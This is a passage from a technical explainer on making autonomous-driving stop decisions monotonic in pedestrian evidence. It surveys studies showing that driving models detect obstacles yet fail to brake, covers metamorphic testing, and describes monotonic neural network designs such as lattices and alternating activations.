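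### Where "pedestrian present" has no fixed direction

Above, *P* is the probability that a person is in the path. A broader input, such as the system's confidence that a pedestrian is present at all, can rise even as the reason to stop weakens.

As the system gets a better view of a person on the pavement, it may become surer both that this is a person and that they are standing clear of the road. Its confidence that a pedestrian is present then rises while *P* falls. The input works better if it means "in the car's path, or able to reach it before the car has passed". A car 5 metres long, travelling at 13.4 m/s and 15 metres from the crossing, clears the crossing in about 1.5 seconds. In that time, a person walking at 1.4 m/s covers 2.1 metres. Someone 1 metre from the car's path could therefore reach it in time, but someone 4 metres away could not unless they ran.

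The designer has to decide how fast a person might move and what speed to assume for the car. If the system keeps using the car's current speed during braking, the expected time to clear the crossing grows as the car slows, so more people count as able to reach its path. The car could then brake to a halt for someone who was never going to cross.

The same definition handles most people behind the car, who are outside its path when it drives forwards and inside it when it reverses. But hard braking could cause a collision with a cyclist riding close behind. Like a following car, that cyclist makes stopping riskier, and so needs a separate input.

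A person waving the car through is a harder case. The wave makes it less likely that the person will step out, so it should lower the redefined *p*, and a higher *p* should still push towards stopping. But the system has to read the wave correctly. Suppose there is a 30% chance that someone at the kerb will step out, and that a wave is 20 times as common among people who wait as among people who step out. After the wave, the chance is still about 2%, or 20 times the threshold, so a car that can only stop or drive on at full speed should stop. A car that can also creep forward at walking pace has a better option, because a collision at that speed does much less harm.

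Suppose the car is already on a railway crossing with a train approaching, a person may be standing just beyond the tracks, and the train hitting the car and its passengers would be three times as bad as the car hitting the person. Stopping then has an expected harm of 3*h* and driving on has at most *h*, so the car should drive off the tracks even if it is certain that the person is there. The formula that assigns no harm to a correct stop gives a threshold of 75%, so a car that used it would stay on the tracks once it was more than 75% sure about the person. A higher *P* still makes driving on more harmful, so the direction of its effect is still correct, but the override fails. Redefining the input doesn't fix this, because the person really is in the path.

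The best way out of danger may be to reverse rather than stop or drive forwards. Asianet Newsable's *Driverless Robotaxi Smashes Through Railroad Barrier After Getting Stuck* describes a Waymo taxi in San Diego that stopped on trolley tracks, then reversed through a lowered barrier as a train approached. The two passengers had already got out, according to Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu*. If one of them had been standing behind the car, a strict override would have kept it on the tracks. That might have been right because the car was empty, although the people on the train would also have been at risk.

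Traffic behind a car can also affect where it stops. In Austin on 7 March 2026, a Waymo stopped between a railroad crossing arm and the tracks. Waymo said the car could not stop before the arm without risking a collision from behind, according to BGR's *Waymo Driverless Taxi Narrowly Avoids Disaster At Railroad Crossing* (2026). The car stopped more than 2.5 metres from the tracks, but Land Line's *Waymo driverless vehicle has close call with train* notes that Texas guidance is to stop at least 15 feet (about 4.6 metres) away.

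Stopping in a live traffic lane can be dangerous even without a train. Land Line also reports that a Waymo stopped across a road in Austin and briefly blocked emergency responders on their way to a mass shooting. If a driver is standing beside a broken-down car on a motorway, an input that means "pedestrian present" might make a self-driving car stop next to them in fast traffic, which would endanger everyone. If the input means "pedestrian in the path" instead, the driver at the roadside doesn't count and the car can pass. If the driver steps into the lane, they count again, and the car should brake despite the risk of being hit from behind.

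People can also exploit a car that stops for them. Griffith's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* reports that a man in San Francisco punched the windows of a Waymo for about six minutes and threatened to kill its three passengers. Waymo's support line told the passengers it would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby. The car left once the man moved far enough away. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) asks whether the car should have tried to get away even at the risk of hitting him.

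The man was both someone the car might hit and a danger to its passengers, so "person near the car" could push towards either stopping or driving away. Two separate inputs, one for a person in the path and one for a threat to the passengers, would each have a fixed direction. If the attacker stood beside the car, the first input would be low and the car could leave. If he stood in front of it, someone would still have to decide how much danger to the passengers justifies driving at a person, because a monotonic constraint doesn't set that threshold.

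### Choosing which inputs to constrain

A constraint in the wrong direction can make a model worse than having no constraint. In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) trained models to predict loan defaults and company bankruptcies on five datasets, and deliberately reversed the constraints in some of the models. The reversed constraints reduced AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks defaulters above other borrowers, by 8.6% on average. Constraints in the right direction reduced it by 0.9%. On the smallest dataset, which had 300 test cases, the loss from the reversed constraints was too small to distinguish from chance. A driving test set with few pedestrians at green lights might likewise fail to reveal a constraint in the wrong direction.

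A loss of accuracy doesn't prove the constraint's direction is wrong. Wang and Gupta give a toy example in which past ratings of job applicants discriminate against older people. A model constrained never to penalise experience matches those ratings less well because it no longer copies the discrimination. Similarly, if the human drivers in a dataset often failed to yield, a correct constraint on *p* would make a model worse at predicting what they did.

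Koklev chose constraints by combining economic reasoning, earlier research, evidence from the training data alone and a check that higher numbers meant what they were supposed to mean. A version for the stopping decision could go like this:

1. Hold everything else fixed and look for a realistic scene in which raising the input makes stopping a worse choice. If there is one, redefine or split the input and try again.
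2. Check that higher readings really do mean a higher probability of danger, including at night, in rain and near posters.
3. Check how the system records missing data. If a failed camera produces *p* = 0, the model will treat the failure as an empty road.
4. If the direction is still unclear, leave the input unconstrained, as Koklev did with ambiguous features.
5. Before adding an override, find the scene in which stopping costs most. If *k*/*h* in that scene is above the override's level, the override needs an exception.

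The results for the five inputs at the crossing are mixed.

| Input | Constrain it? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian signal *p* | Yes, if it means "in the path or able to reach it in time" | A higher value always makes driving on more costly |
| Green light *g* | No | It usually lowers *P*, but people may still be crossing just after it turns green |
| Following car *f* | No | It makes hard braking worse, but is a reason to begin gentle braking earlier |
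| Speed *v* | No | Higher speed makes a hit worse, but also makes a stop harsher and gets the car past sooner |
| Free distance *d* | Probably | Less distance makes braking more urgent if the evidence is strong |

The hardest decision is whether to constrain the free distance, *d*. When *p* is high, the constraint is useful because it keeps the model from driving on just because the car is already close. But when the evidence is very weak, slowing gently from 60 metres may be worthwhile while an emergency stop from 15 metres is not. A constraint on *d* would force the car to brake in both cases, causing some hard false stops. A designer could reduce these by applying the constraint only when *p* is above a chosen level.

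## How learned driving models weigh a pedestrian, and how to test it

### Why training can leave the pedestrian with too little weight

Suppose a training set records 1,000,000 approaches to a green light, and someone is in the car's path in 50 of them. A model that always drives on is right 99.995% of the time. Teaching it to stop for all 50 people would raise its accuracy by 0.005 percentage points, which may be less than the difference between training runs.

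Most driving models predict a speed or a path, but the arithmetic is much the same. If the model keeps to 13.4 m/s in 50 scenes out of a million where the human driver stopped, those mistakes add 0.00067 m/s to its average error. Improving every prediction by 0.001 m/s would reduce the average more than correcting all 50 mistakes. Many training methods square the errors so that large ones count for more, but even then the 50 mistakes add only as much to the total as an error of about 0.09 m/s in every scene.

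The model may not even need to respond to the pedestrian to do well in those 50 scenes. A driver who brakes at 3 m/s² from 13.4 m/s takes about 4.5 seconds to stop, which is 45 images at ten per second. After the first half-second, the car's recent speeds show that it is slowing, and "carry on slowing" predicts the driver's next action almost as well as seeing the person does. The model therefore gains much from responding to the person in only about 5 of the 45 images. Researchers call a rule like "carry on slowing" a shortcut because it works on the training data without capturing the real reason for the action.

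De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine described the problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). They imagine a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that can see the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. It matches the recordings well but fails on the road, because the light only comes on once the car is already braking. The same network drives better if it is trained with the dashboard covered. A car's speed history can mislead a model in the same way, because falling speed results from braking and can't prompt the car to start braking.

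*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes an older medical case in which recorded outcomes were misleading too. In the 1990s, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. One model learned that asthma lowers the risk. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the rule to send these patients home would have taken away the care that kept them alive. The most accurate model was a neural network, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because nobody could tell what similar rules it had learned.

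The reversed trend in Wang and Gupta's credit card data probably came from having too few examples, so more data might have corrected it. But more pneumonia records would only have strengthened the asthma rule. Driving records could produce a similar rule. Drivers brake when they see a child in the road, so few of those scenes end in a collision, and a model trained to predict collisions might learn that a child in the road makes a collision less likely. A monotonic constraint would forbid both this rule and the asthma rule, regardless of the data.

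Training on ordinary driving may weaken a model's response to pedestrians. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of ReCogDrive, a vision-language-action model, saved at three stages of its training. The study inserted a standing pedestrian into real scenes, at the point the car would reach in two seconds. It measured how much more often the model planned a safe path when the pedestrian was visible than when it planned without seeing them. Across the stages, the model's score for ordinary driving rose from 84.1 to 86.5 and then 90.8 out of 100. The gain in safe plans fell from 5.0 percentage points to 1.4 and then 0.6. These figures cover cars travelling below 20 km/h. The first two versions also differed in the part of the network that produces the path, so the training data may not explain the whole decline.

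### Obstacles that the model detects but does not stop for

A model that plans to drive into an obstacle may have failed to detect it, or may be unable to produce a path that stops. It may also be able to detect the obstacle and plan a stop, but give the obstacle too little weight. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these faults apart in Alpamayo-1.5, a vision-language-action model from Nvidia, where one of the researchers works. The model receives images from four cameras and a record of the car's recent motion, writes a short explanation of what the car should do, and then generates a path for the next 6.4 seconds.

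The researchers used matched pairs of scenes from a driving simulator. Both scenes in a pair had the same location and car motion, and differed only in whether a stationary obstacle stood 8 to 30 metres ahead. Across 144 scenes with an obstacle, 58.1% of the model's planned paths passed through the obstacle. At six sites that the researchers held back for a separate test, 65.0% did.

To find out whether the model had detected the obstacles, they trained a simple classifier on the output of its vision component. The classifier separated scenes with an obstacle from empty ones with an AUC of 0.998, which means that, given one scene of each kind, it would pick out the one with the obstacle 99.8% of the time. The information was therefore in the model, but in every scene with an obstacle 8 to 12 metres away, its planned path ran into the obstacle. At 8 metres, most paths slowed almost to a stop,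 but too late to avoid a collision.

They then tested what determined how far the car planned to travel by changing one input at a time in 120 recorded clips. Removing the motion history changed the planned distance roughly ten times as much as blanking out the cameras did, and swapping the written explanation for another had the smallest effect. In 120 clips that Nvidia had flagged as unusual, with roadworks or dense crowds, for example, the ratio was about 12. Cercola and colleagues point out that earlier studies had found a similar reliance on the car's own motion. In one, planners hardly changed their paths when the camera images were badly corrupted.

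A good planner would also do some of this. A model that doesn't receive the car's speed can't predict how far the car will travel in six seconds, so removing the speed is bound to matter. The researchers also report that, in 273 recorded scenes, the planned distance had a correlation of 0.65 with the car's speed and 0.01 with the distance to the obstacle. But most of those obstacles were cars parked at the kerb, and none required braking. The matched pairs are stronger evidence because the obstacle in them did block the car's path.

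A planned path that hits something might still be harmless if the model corrects it a moment later. The researchers therefore ran closed-loop tests, in which the car moves, receives new images and plans again. They placed a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead in 24 scenes reconstructed from real recordings. The model had driven 18 of these scenes without a front collision before the vehicle was added, and it had one in 13 of those 18 afterwards. It could have stopped by braking at 0.35 to 1.4 m/s², less than the 2 m/s² of gentle braking at the crossing.

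An inserted vehicle might look artificial, so the researchers also took cars already in the recordings and stopped them at positions from their recorded paths. In 24 scenes, the model had to brake to avoid the stopped car, and it hit the car in 13 of them. When the same car kept moving, the model hit it in none of those scenes.

In those 24 scenes, the model slowed by about 2 m/s when the other car stopped, compared with the runs in which the other car drove on. A monotonic constraint would not have prevented these collisions, because the model's response was already in the right direction but too small. Preventing them would take a minimum effect large enough to stop the model's car, or an override.

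### Guiding the path while the model generates it

Cercola and colleagues next asked whether Alpamayo-1.5 could produce a safe stop at all. The model generates a path by starting from random noise and adjusting it in a series of small steps until it looks like real driving. They left the network unchanged and added a push to every step:

*x*ₖ₊₁ = *x*ₖ + Δ*t* · *N*(*x*ₖ) − *η*ₖ ∇*E*(*x*ₖ)

Here *x*ₖ is the unfinished path after *k* steps, *N* is the change that the network proposes and Δ*t* is the size of the step. *E* is a penalty for unsafe paths, which they call an energy. The symbol ∇*E* stands for the direction in which the penalty rises fastest, so subtracting it moves the path towards a lower penalty. The strength of the push is *η*ₖ. The procedure works like this:

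1. **Describe the obstacle.** The guidance needs the distance to the obstacle's centre, half the obstacle's length and a number *g* from 0 to 1 that switches the guidance on.
2. **Work out where the car must stop.** It subtracts the obstacle's half-length, the distance from the car's reference point to its front bumper, and a safety margin. With invented values of 25, 2, 4 and 1 metres, the car may travel 18 metres.
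3. **Score the path.** The penalty grows roughly with the square of the overshoot. Before weighting, a path of 30 metres has a penalty of about 144 and a path of 20 metres about 4.5. Points near the end of the path count for more. Smaller penalties discourage excessive speed, reversing and jerky motion.
4. **Move the path.** The guidance shifts each point slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty. The push starts weak, becomes strongest halfway through the process and then fades.
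5. **Repeat.** The network proposes its next change from the shifted path.

The penalty for passing the stopping point can only shorten the path, so raising *g* pushes the plan towards stopping. The constraint is soft, because the network's own steps may undo part of this effect. A fixed rule layer, by contrast, acts on a finished plan. The extra calculation took 3.8 milliseconds, but the model itself needed 2.3 seconds for each new plan in this setup. A car at 13.4 m/s travels about 31 metres in that time.

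In the main test, the researchers supplied the obstacle's exact position. They then tried to estimate it from the model's internal values. The table gives the share of paths that passed through the obstacle.

| Source of the obstacle's position | Original sites | New sites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No guidance | 58.1% | 65.0% |
| Exact position | 14.5% | 6.0% |
| Summary of the wide camera's values | 13.4% | 28.6% |
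| The same, with a telephoto camera added | 16.1% | 18.5% |
| Wide camera, keeping track of where in the image each value came from | 16.3% | 11.7% |

With the exact position, all the remaining failures at the original sites came from obstacles 8 metres away, where a car or lorry left no room to stop. About a quarter of the original failures were therefore probably unavoidable, so 58.1% is too high an estimate of how often the model made a bad choice. The 13.4% in the middle row is less impressive than it looks because that version of the guidance also shortened planned paths on empty roads by an average of 4.6 metres, which is a mild kind of false stop.

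In the 24 closed-loop scenes where the car had to brake, guidance reduced collisions from 13 to none. The median closest distance between the two cars rose from about zero to 18 metres. However, the researchers supplied the exact position and kept the guidance on throughout. The result shows that Alpamayo-1.5 can plan a safe stop when guidance forces it to, but deciding when to apply that guidance is harder.

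The estimates that had worked in the first simulator failed on the reconstructed scenes. After retraining, they separated vehicles from empty road more reliably than stopped vehicles from moving ones. The second distinction matters because a car that brakes for every moving vehicle ahead would be useless in traffic. The researchers also tried using the model's written explanation as a trigger. Adding it to their best visual detector raised the share of hazards caught by only 0.9 percentage points and the false alarm rate by 16.7 points.

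Two other models, Senna and VaVAM, failed in related ways. Senna chooses an action in words. It chose to slow down or stop in 12% of scenes, both with and without an obstacle, although its text often mentioned the stopped vehicle. Changing the speed in its input did change how often it braked. VaVAM receives only video, with no speed input. Fewer of its planned paths hit the obstacle, but in closed-loop tests it collided as often as Alpamayo-1.5 and left the road in most runs. The three models differ in so many ways that the comparison can't identify a common cause.

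All the obstacles were stationary and were either simulated or repositioned by editing a reconstruction. The closed-loop tests used only vehicles, and the researchers give no separate figure for people.

### Pedestrians inserted into real scenes

Theodoridis and colleagues supply the missing evidence on pedestrians. They rendered 3D figures of people into real recordings, in every camera view and earlier image that a model would receive. Some figures stood in the car's path, and others walked into that path at 1.4 m/s. The car would have reached them in 0.5 to 2 seconds if it had kept driving as recorded. The edited images matched the originals except at the figure and its shadow.

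For a pedestrian two seconds ahead, the table shows how many percentage points more often each model planned a safe path when the pedestrian was visible than when the pedestrian was not. The researchers tested the two Alpamayo models on Nvidia recordings, which resemble their training data, and the others on the public NAVSIM dataset.

| Model | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian |
| --- | --- | --- |
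| AutoVLA | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| ReCogDrive | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| DriveWAM | +0.1 | +2.1 |
| SimWAM | +0.2 | +0.7 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | +35.1 | +35.7 |
| Alpamayo 2 | +34.1 | +15.9 |

Four of the six models hardly responded. Even in the best case, Alpamayo 1.5 with a standing pedestrian, 62% of the plans were unsafe. Alpamayo 2, the newer model, recognised the standing pedestrian about as often as Alpamayo 1.5 but planned to brake less. ReCogDrive may even have responded in the wrong direction. With a pedestrian half a second ahead, its average speed at impact was 0.3 to 0.5 km/h higher when the pedestrian was visible, though chance may explain so small a difference.

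In most scenes with an inserted pedestrian, the Alpamayo models wrote that the car should slow down or stop because of the pedestrian, but then usually planned a path that braked too little. Even with the explanation replaced by an order to stop immediately, most plans still ended in a collision. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with four models. After subtracting the effect of rewording alone, it found that reversing the explanation's meaning had a small effect compared with blanking the cameras. An engineer therefore can't judge how much weight a model gives a pedestrian by reading its explanation.

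Theodoridis and colleagues ran a standard object detector on the edited pictures to check whether the models might have treated the figures as flaws in the image. The detector found the inserted person or car in 99.3% of the pictures. The researchers also tested three of the models on real stationary vehicles, changing only the reported speed of the car being driven. When that car was 1.5 seconds from impact, at most 1% of the plans were safe, although braking at 3 m/s² or less would have been enough.

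These tests covered speeds from 5 to 40 km/h, so they don't include a car approaching a crossing at 30 mph (48 km/h).

The researchers also found that ReCogDrive could learn to brake with modest extra training. They made 11,742 scenes with an object in the car's path and gave each an invented target path in which the car braked as hard as needed, up to 8 m/s², aiming to stop one metre short of the object. Another 11,742 scenes had the same objects off to the side, so that the model could not just learn to brake whenever it detected an inserted object. They mixed in ordinary scenes and retrained only the part of the network that produces the path.

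The gain in safe plans, averaged over pedestrians, cars and all four distances, rose from 0.5 to 41.4 percentage points. The score for ordinary driving fell only from 86.2 to 86.0. The retrained model also braked for animals, which were not in the extra training, and its share of safe plans for real stationary vehicles rose from 6.8% to 54.2%. A quarter of those vehicle tests put the car half a second from impact, when braking alone was usually too late, so the best possible result was well below 100%.

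This is good evidence for learned weighting. The network already had the information it needed, and examples of hard braking taught it to use that information. Reinforcement learning would probably have been slower, because it can only strengthen behaviour that the model tries. The model made 32 attempts at each of 300 scenes with an obstacle, and reinforcement would have strengthened a safe path in only 1.3% of the scenes. But extra training can't guarantee that the model will brake in scenes unlike the examples.

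### Metamorphic testing

Comparing a scene with and without a pedestrian is a form of metamorphic testing. The method is useful when a tester doesn't know the correct output but does know how the output should change. For example, a tester who can't calculate the sine of *x* can still check that a program gives the same answer for *x* and *x* + 2π. Likewise, nobody can state the one correct speed for a street scene, but a driver should usually go slower if someone is in the road. If *F*(*x*) is the speed that a model chooses for image *x*, and *x*′ is the same image with a pedestrian added, the test requires

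*F*(*x*′) < *F*(*x*)

This is stricter than a monotonic constraint, because a model that ignores pedestrians fails the test.

*A Declarative Metamorphic Testing Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) describes RMT, a tool that turns written rules into such tests. A tester types a sentence such as "If a pedestrian appears on the roadside, the ego-vehicle should slow down". RMT cuts a pedestrian out of another picture and pastes them at the edge of the road, skipping pictures where something already stands there. It then runs the model on the original and edited pictures and compares the speeds. A rule can also require a slowdown of at least 30%, or a greater slowdown when the pedestrian is closer.

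In *SMET*, Ao and Pan (2021) ran a similar test with pedestrians on the road itself. Both teams tested the same three network designs (Epoch, VGG16 and ResNet101), which predict a speed from a single image, but trained them on different recordings.

| Test | Image sets per model | Epoch | VGG16 | ResNet101 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deng and colleagues: any slowdown | 532 | 55% | 9% | 13% |
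| The same, at least 30% slower | 532 | 98% | 96% | 96% |
| The same, slower again when closer | 335 | 71% | 34% | 22% |
| Ao and Pan: any slowdown | 1,200 | 74% | 78% | 77% |

The figures are violation rates, so lower is better. (Elsewhere, Deng and colleagues give 86% instead of 9% for VGG16. The 86% is probably an error, because the closer-pedestrian test includes the same requirement and its violation rate was only 34%.) The large difference between the two teams' results shows that a violation rate depends heavily on the training data and on how the tester edits the picture.

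Comparing the networks within the first study is more useful because it shows a difference that ordinary accuracy did not reveal. Epoch broke the basic pedestrian rule about six times as often as VGG16, even though the networks' average errors in predicting speed were almost the same, between 3.0 and 3.3.

*AUTOMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) automated more of the process, using language models to convert 110 traffic rules from Germany and California into tests. Another model described each recorded scene so that the software could choose a suitable rule, and an image generator then edited the scene. The researchers tested six driving networks and found violation rates of 9% to 28%. Those rates combine all the rules, including ones about weather and road signs, with no separate figure for pedestrians.

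These networks are much simpler than the models of 2026, and their results are now mainly of historical interest. The method is still used, with better editing and stronger comparisons. Manalu and colleagues take the opposite approach and remove the object cited in a model's explanation of its action. Theodoridis and colleagues also describe a September 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, who erased pedestrians near the car's path and found that planners had rarely been avoiding them.

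### What these tests can miss

Editing a picture may change more than the tester intended. As a check, Ao and Pan altered the buildings beside the road, which should not affect the speed. The predicted speed still changed by more than 1 m/s in 14% to 20% of tests, so some apparent responses to a pedestrian may be responses to the editing. Fewer than half of Liang and colleagues' edited scenes passed automatic checks. One edit that added pedestrians also removed some trees.

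The required change can also be wrong. A person standing at the roadside does not always call for slower driving, let alone a 30% reduction in speed. Deng and colleagues asked experienced drivers to rate how reasonable a sample of predictions was. The typical rating for predictions that broke the roadside pedestrian rules was 6 out of 7, though the sample contained few of them. Drivers who reviewed Liang and colleagues' results saw nothing wrong in about a third of the cases the software had flagged.

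The same review found the opposite mistake. After the software added a red light to one scene, the car slowed down and passed the test, but the drivers expected it to stop.

None of these studies varied the traffic light and the pedestrian together, which the crossing example requires. A tester could make four versions of each scene, with the pedestrian present or absent and the light green or not. The tester would need to record the final decision as well as the score. In the invented score *z*, for example, a pedestrian whose presence is certain adds 3 whatever the light shows, but the car still drives on when the light is green.

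Most of the tests are also open-loop, meaning they score one plan without the car carrying it out. An open-loop test would fail a model that brakes slightly late, even though the model may recover at the next step. These tests can also miss failures. When Cercola and colleagues repeatedly fed VaVAM the same image, none of its paths hit the obstacle, but only because they were too short to reach it.

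Finally, a test covers a limited number of scenes. If a model violates the requirement in a fraction *q* of all scenes, the chance of finding no violation in *n* independent pairs is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, which is approximately

*q* = 3 / *n*

If 3,000 independent pairs produce no violation, the true violation rate is probably below 0.1%. The guided version of Alpamayo-1.5 had no collisions in 24 scenes, so its true collision rate could still be as high as about 12%.

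A violation rate of 0.1% may still be too high. If a fleet makes a million green-light approaches a day and meets someone in its path on 50 of them, it would fail to respond properly about once every 20 days. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million pairs with no violations.

The pairs must also be independent and resemble the scenes the car will encounter. If 3,000 pairs come from only 30 streets, and the model tends to pass or fail scenes on the same street together, the result may be little more informative than 30 independent tests, which give a limit of about 10%. A low overall failure rate can also hide a dangerous combination of conditions. If one scene in 2,000 has a green light, heavy rain and a car close behind, a model could fail in every such scene and still have an overall failure rate of only 0.05%. The limit never reaches zero, however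 many tests a model passes. Ruling out violations altogether requires a proof that covers every possible input, or a model whose structure makes them impossible.

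## Models that are monotonic by construction

The oldest way to make a neural network monotonic is to forbid negative weights. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant and passes the total through an activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. If no weight is negative and the activation function never decreases as its input rises, raising an input to the network can't lower the output of any unit in the first layer. Those outputs are the inputs to the second layer, so the same argument applies to every layer up to the final output. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026), a paper on modelling materials, gives a short proof of this. Its network stores unrestricted numbers and squares them to get the weights, so ordinary training can change the stored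 numbers in any direction without producing a negative weight.

A network can be made monotonic by keeping its weights non-negative, an approach that *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Runje and Shankaranarayana, 2023) traces to a 1993 paper by Archer and Wang. The constraint holds for every possible input, but with ReLU activations the network can represent only convex functions.

ReLU is convex, which means that its graph bends only upwards and never rises above the straight line between two of its points. Adding ReLUs with non-negative weights, or feeding one into another, gives another convex function. Suppose the score should be 0, 0.8 and 1 when the pedestrian signal *p* is 0, 0.5 and 1. A convex score that is correct at both ends can't be higher than 0.5 in the middle, because the straight line between the ends passes through 0.5 there. Adding more units doesn't help. Runje and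 Shankaranarayana tried to fit the curve *x*³, which bends downwards below zero and upwards above it, and found no significant improvement from using 32 units instead of 2.

With only one input, a designer could avoid this limit by moving the threshold for stopping, but the limit matters more when the model combines inputs. Suppose a car has one pedestrian signal from its camera and another from its lidar, and should stop when both are above 0.5. If the camera signal is 1 and the lidar signal is 0.2, the car should drive on, since the camera may be picking up a poster of a person. It should also drive on if the two values are swapped. The score must therefore be zero or less in both scenes. A scene where both signals are 0.6 is halfway between them, so a convex score is zero or less there too, and the car drives on even though both signals are above 0.5.

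S-shaped activations such as the sigmoid, which level off at both ends, avoid this problem. Daniels and Velikova proved in 2010 that a network with sigmoids and non-negative weights can approximate any continuous monotonic function over a limited range of inputs, with no more hidden layers (those before the output) than inputs. But these networks are hard to train, because once a unit has levelled off, changing its weights barely changes its output.

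### How weather and road type can enter

The constraint on *p* doesn't need to restrict the other inputs. Runje and Shankaranarayana mark each input with 1 if the output must never fall as it rises, −1 if the output must never rise, and 0 if the input is free. First-layer weights must be non-negative for inputs marked 1 and non-positive for inputs marked −1, but can have either sign for free inputs. All weights in later layers must be non-negative. With *p* marked 1, every path from *p* to the output therefore has only non-negative weights. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) notes that this adds no trainable parameters.

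Here is a small invented network in which *r* is 1 in rain and 0 in dry weather:

*h*₁ = ReLU(3*p* + 2*r* − 2)

*h*₂ = ReLU(*p* − *r*)

*s* = *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1

Rain has a positive weight in one unit and a negative weight in the other. When *p* rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the score *s* rises from −0.6 to 0.2 in dry weather and from 0.2 to 1.4 in rain. At *p* = 0.4, the car therefore stops only if it is raining. Rain changes how much *p* raises the score, but no choice of weights for rain could make a higher *p* lower the score.

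In this small network the score is still convex in both the weather and *p*. Runje and Shankaranarayana describe another layout that avoids restricting the free inputs. Any ordinary network can process them first, and its outputs then enter the first monotonic layer along with *p*. Those outputs don't change if the weather and road type stay fixed, so the guarantee for *p* still holds.

This layout can defeat the purpose of the constraint if the free branch receives the camera image. When a person steps out, *p* rises, but the image changes too. The free branch might have learned that drivers with a green light tend to keep going at busy crossings, and it could lower the score by more than *p* raises it. The model would still meet the constraint, which only covers changes in *p* while the image stays the same. A designer can prevent this by giving the free branch only weather, road type and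 map data, but the branch then loses everything else in the image that might have been useful.

### Minimums, maximums and lattices

Sill's 1997 min-max network avoids the convexity limit in a different way. It divides several linear functions with non-negative weights into groups, takes the largest value in each group, and outputs the smallest of those values. Neither step can make the output fall when an input rises. The rule for the two sensors is min(*p*_camera, *p*_lidar) − 0.5, which is above zero only when both signals are above 0.5.

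Runje and Shankaranarayana write that min-max networks are very difficult to train and that nobody uses them in practice. Training is difficult partly because a single linear function determines the output in any scene, so each training example adjusts only that function. Igel's 2024 version replaces the sharp minimum and maximum with smooth ones, which lets an example adjust many functions at once. Alavi and colleagues needed a flexible monotonic function for their safety proofs, so they designed another network of this general kind, the Max-Monotone Network. They proved that it can approximate any monotonic function.

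A lattice is a table of values with interpolation between them. Maya Gupta and colleagues developed monotonic versions in 2016. With two inputs, *p* and the green light *g*, the table has four corners:

| | *p* = 0 | *p* = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Light not green | −1 | 2 |
| Light green | −5 | 1 |

At a green light with *p* = 0.5, the score is halfway between −5 and 1, or −2. To guarantee that the score never falls as *p* rises, training only has to keep each value on the right at least as high as the one to its left. The table also makes the model easy to inspect. Both values on the right are above zero, so the car always stops when a pedestrian is certain to be present.

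The table doubles in size with each extra input. Five inputs need 32 corners, and 20 need more than a million. Deep lattice networks, which You and colleagues introduced in 2017, combine many small lattices with curves that rescale each input. Runje and Shankaranarayana called them the most widely used monotonic method in practice, but complained that they are rigid and need many parameters.

### Activations that bend both ways

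Runje and Shankaranarayana's own solution is to use three activations in the same layer. If the first is ReLU, they are:

- max(*x*, 0), which is ReLU and bends upwards
- min(*x*, 0), which is ReLU rotated by half a turn and bends downwards
- *x* limited to the range from −1 to 1, which levels off at both ends

None of them ever falls, so the network is still monotonic if its weights are non-negative. The score that a convex function couldn't produce is now easy:

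*s* = 0.4*p* + 1.2 min(*p*, 0.5)

This gives 0, 0.8 and 1 at *p* = 0, 0.5 and 1. Runje and Shankaranarayana proved that their design can approximate any continuous monotonic function, again with at most as many layers as inputs. The proof uses only the third activation. In their experiments, networks that relied mostly on the other two were easier to train and more accurate, and the best ones had far fewer layers than the proof allows.

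Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, explain why so few layers are enough. They call an activation left-saturating if it approaches a fixed value as its input becomes very negative, and right-saturating if it does so as its input becomes very large. ReLU is left-saturating, and its rotated version is right-saturating. They prove that a network with non-negative weights and three hidden layers can pass exactly through any finite set of points on a non-decreasing function, provided that its activations are non-decreasing and alternate from layer to layer (left, right, left or right, left, right).

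Alternating removes the convexity limit because a ReLU applied after a rotated ReLU can produce a step:

max(min(*αx* − 0.5, 0) + 1, 0)

If *α* is large, this jumps from 0 to 1 near *x* = 0 and is flat on both sides. A step bends upwards at the bottom and downwards at the top, so it is neither convex nor concave, and a sum of steps can follow any rising curve. A step of 0.8 at *p* = 0.25 and another of 0.2 at *p* = 0.75 give the required scores of 0, 0.8 and 1 at the three points.

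With several inputs, the proof orders the training scenes by score. The first layer draws boundaries that separate pairs of scenes. The next two layers combine these boundaries into one region for each scene, containing that scene and all those with higher scores. The output then sums the increase from one score to the next for every region that contains the current scene, which gives that scene's score.

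Sartor and colleagues also found that forbidding positive weights works better than forbidding negative ones. Each layer without positive weights reverses the direction of its inputs' effect, so the output of a network with an even number of these layers still rises with its inputs. A ReLU between two such layers behaves like a rotated ReLU between layers with non-negative weights, so the network in effect alternates between the two activations while using only ReLU. Four such layers can approximate any monotonic function.

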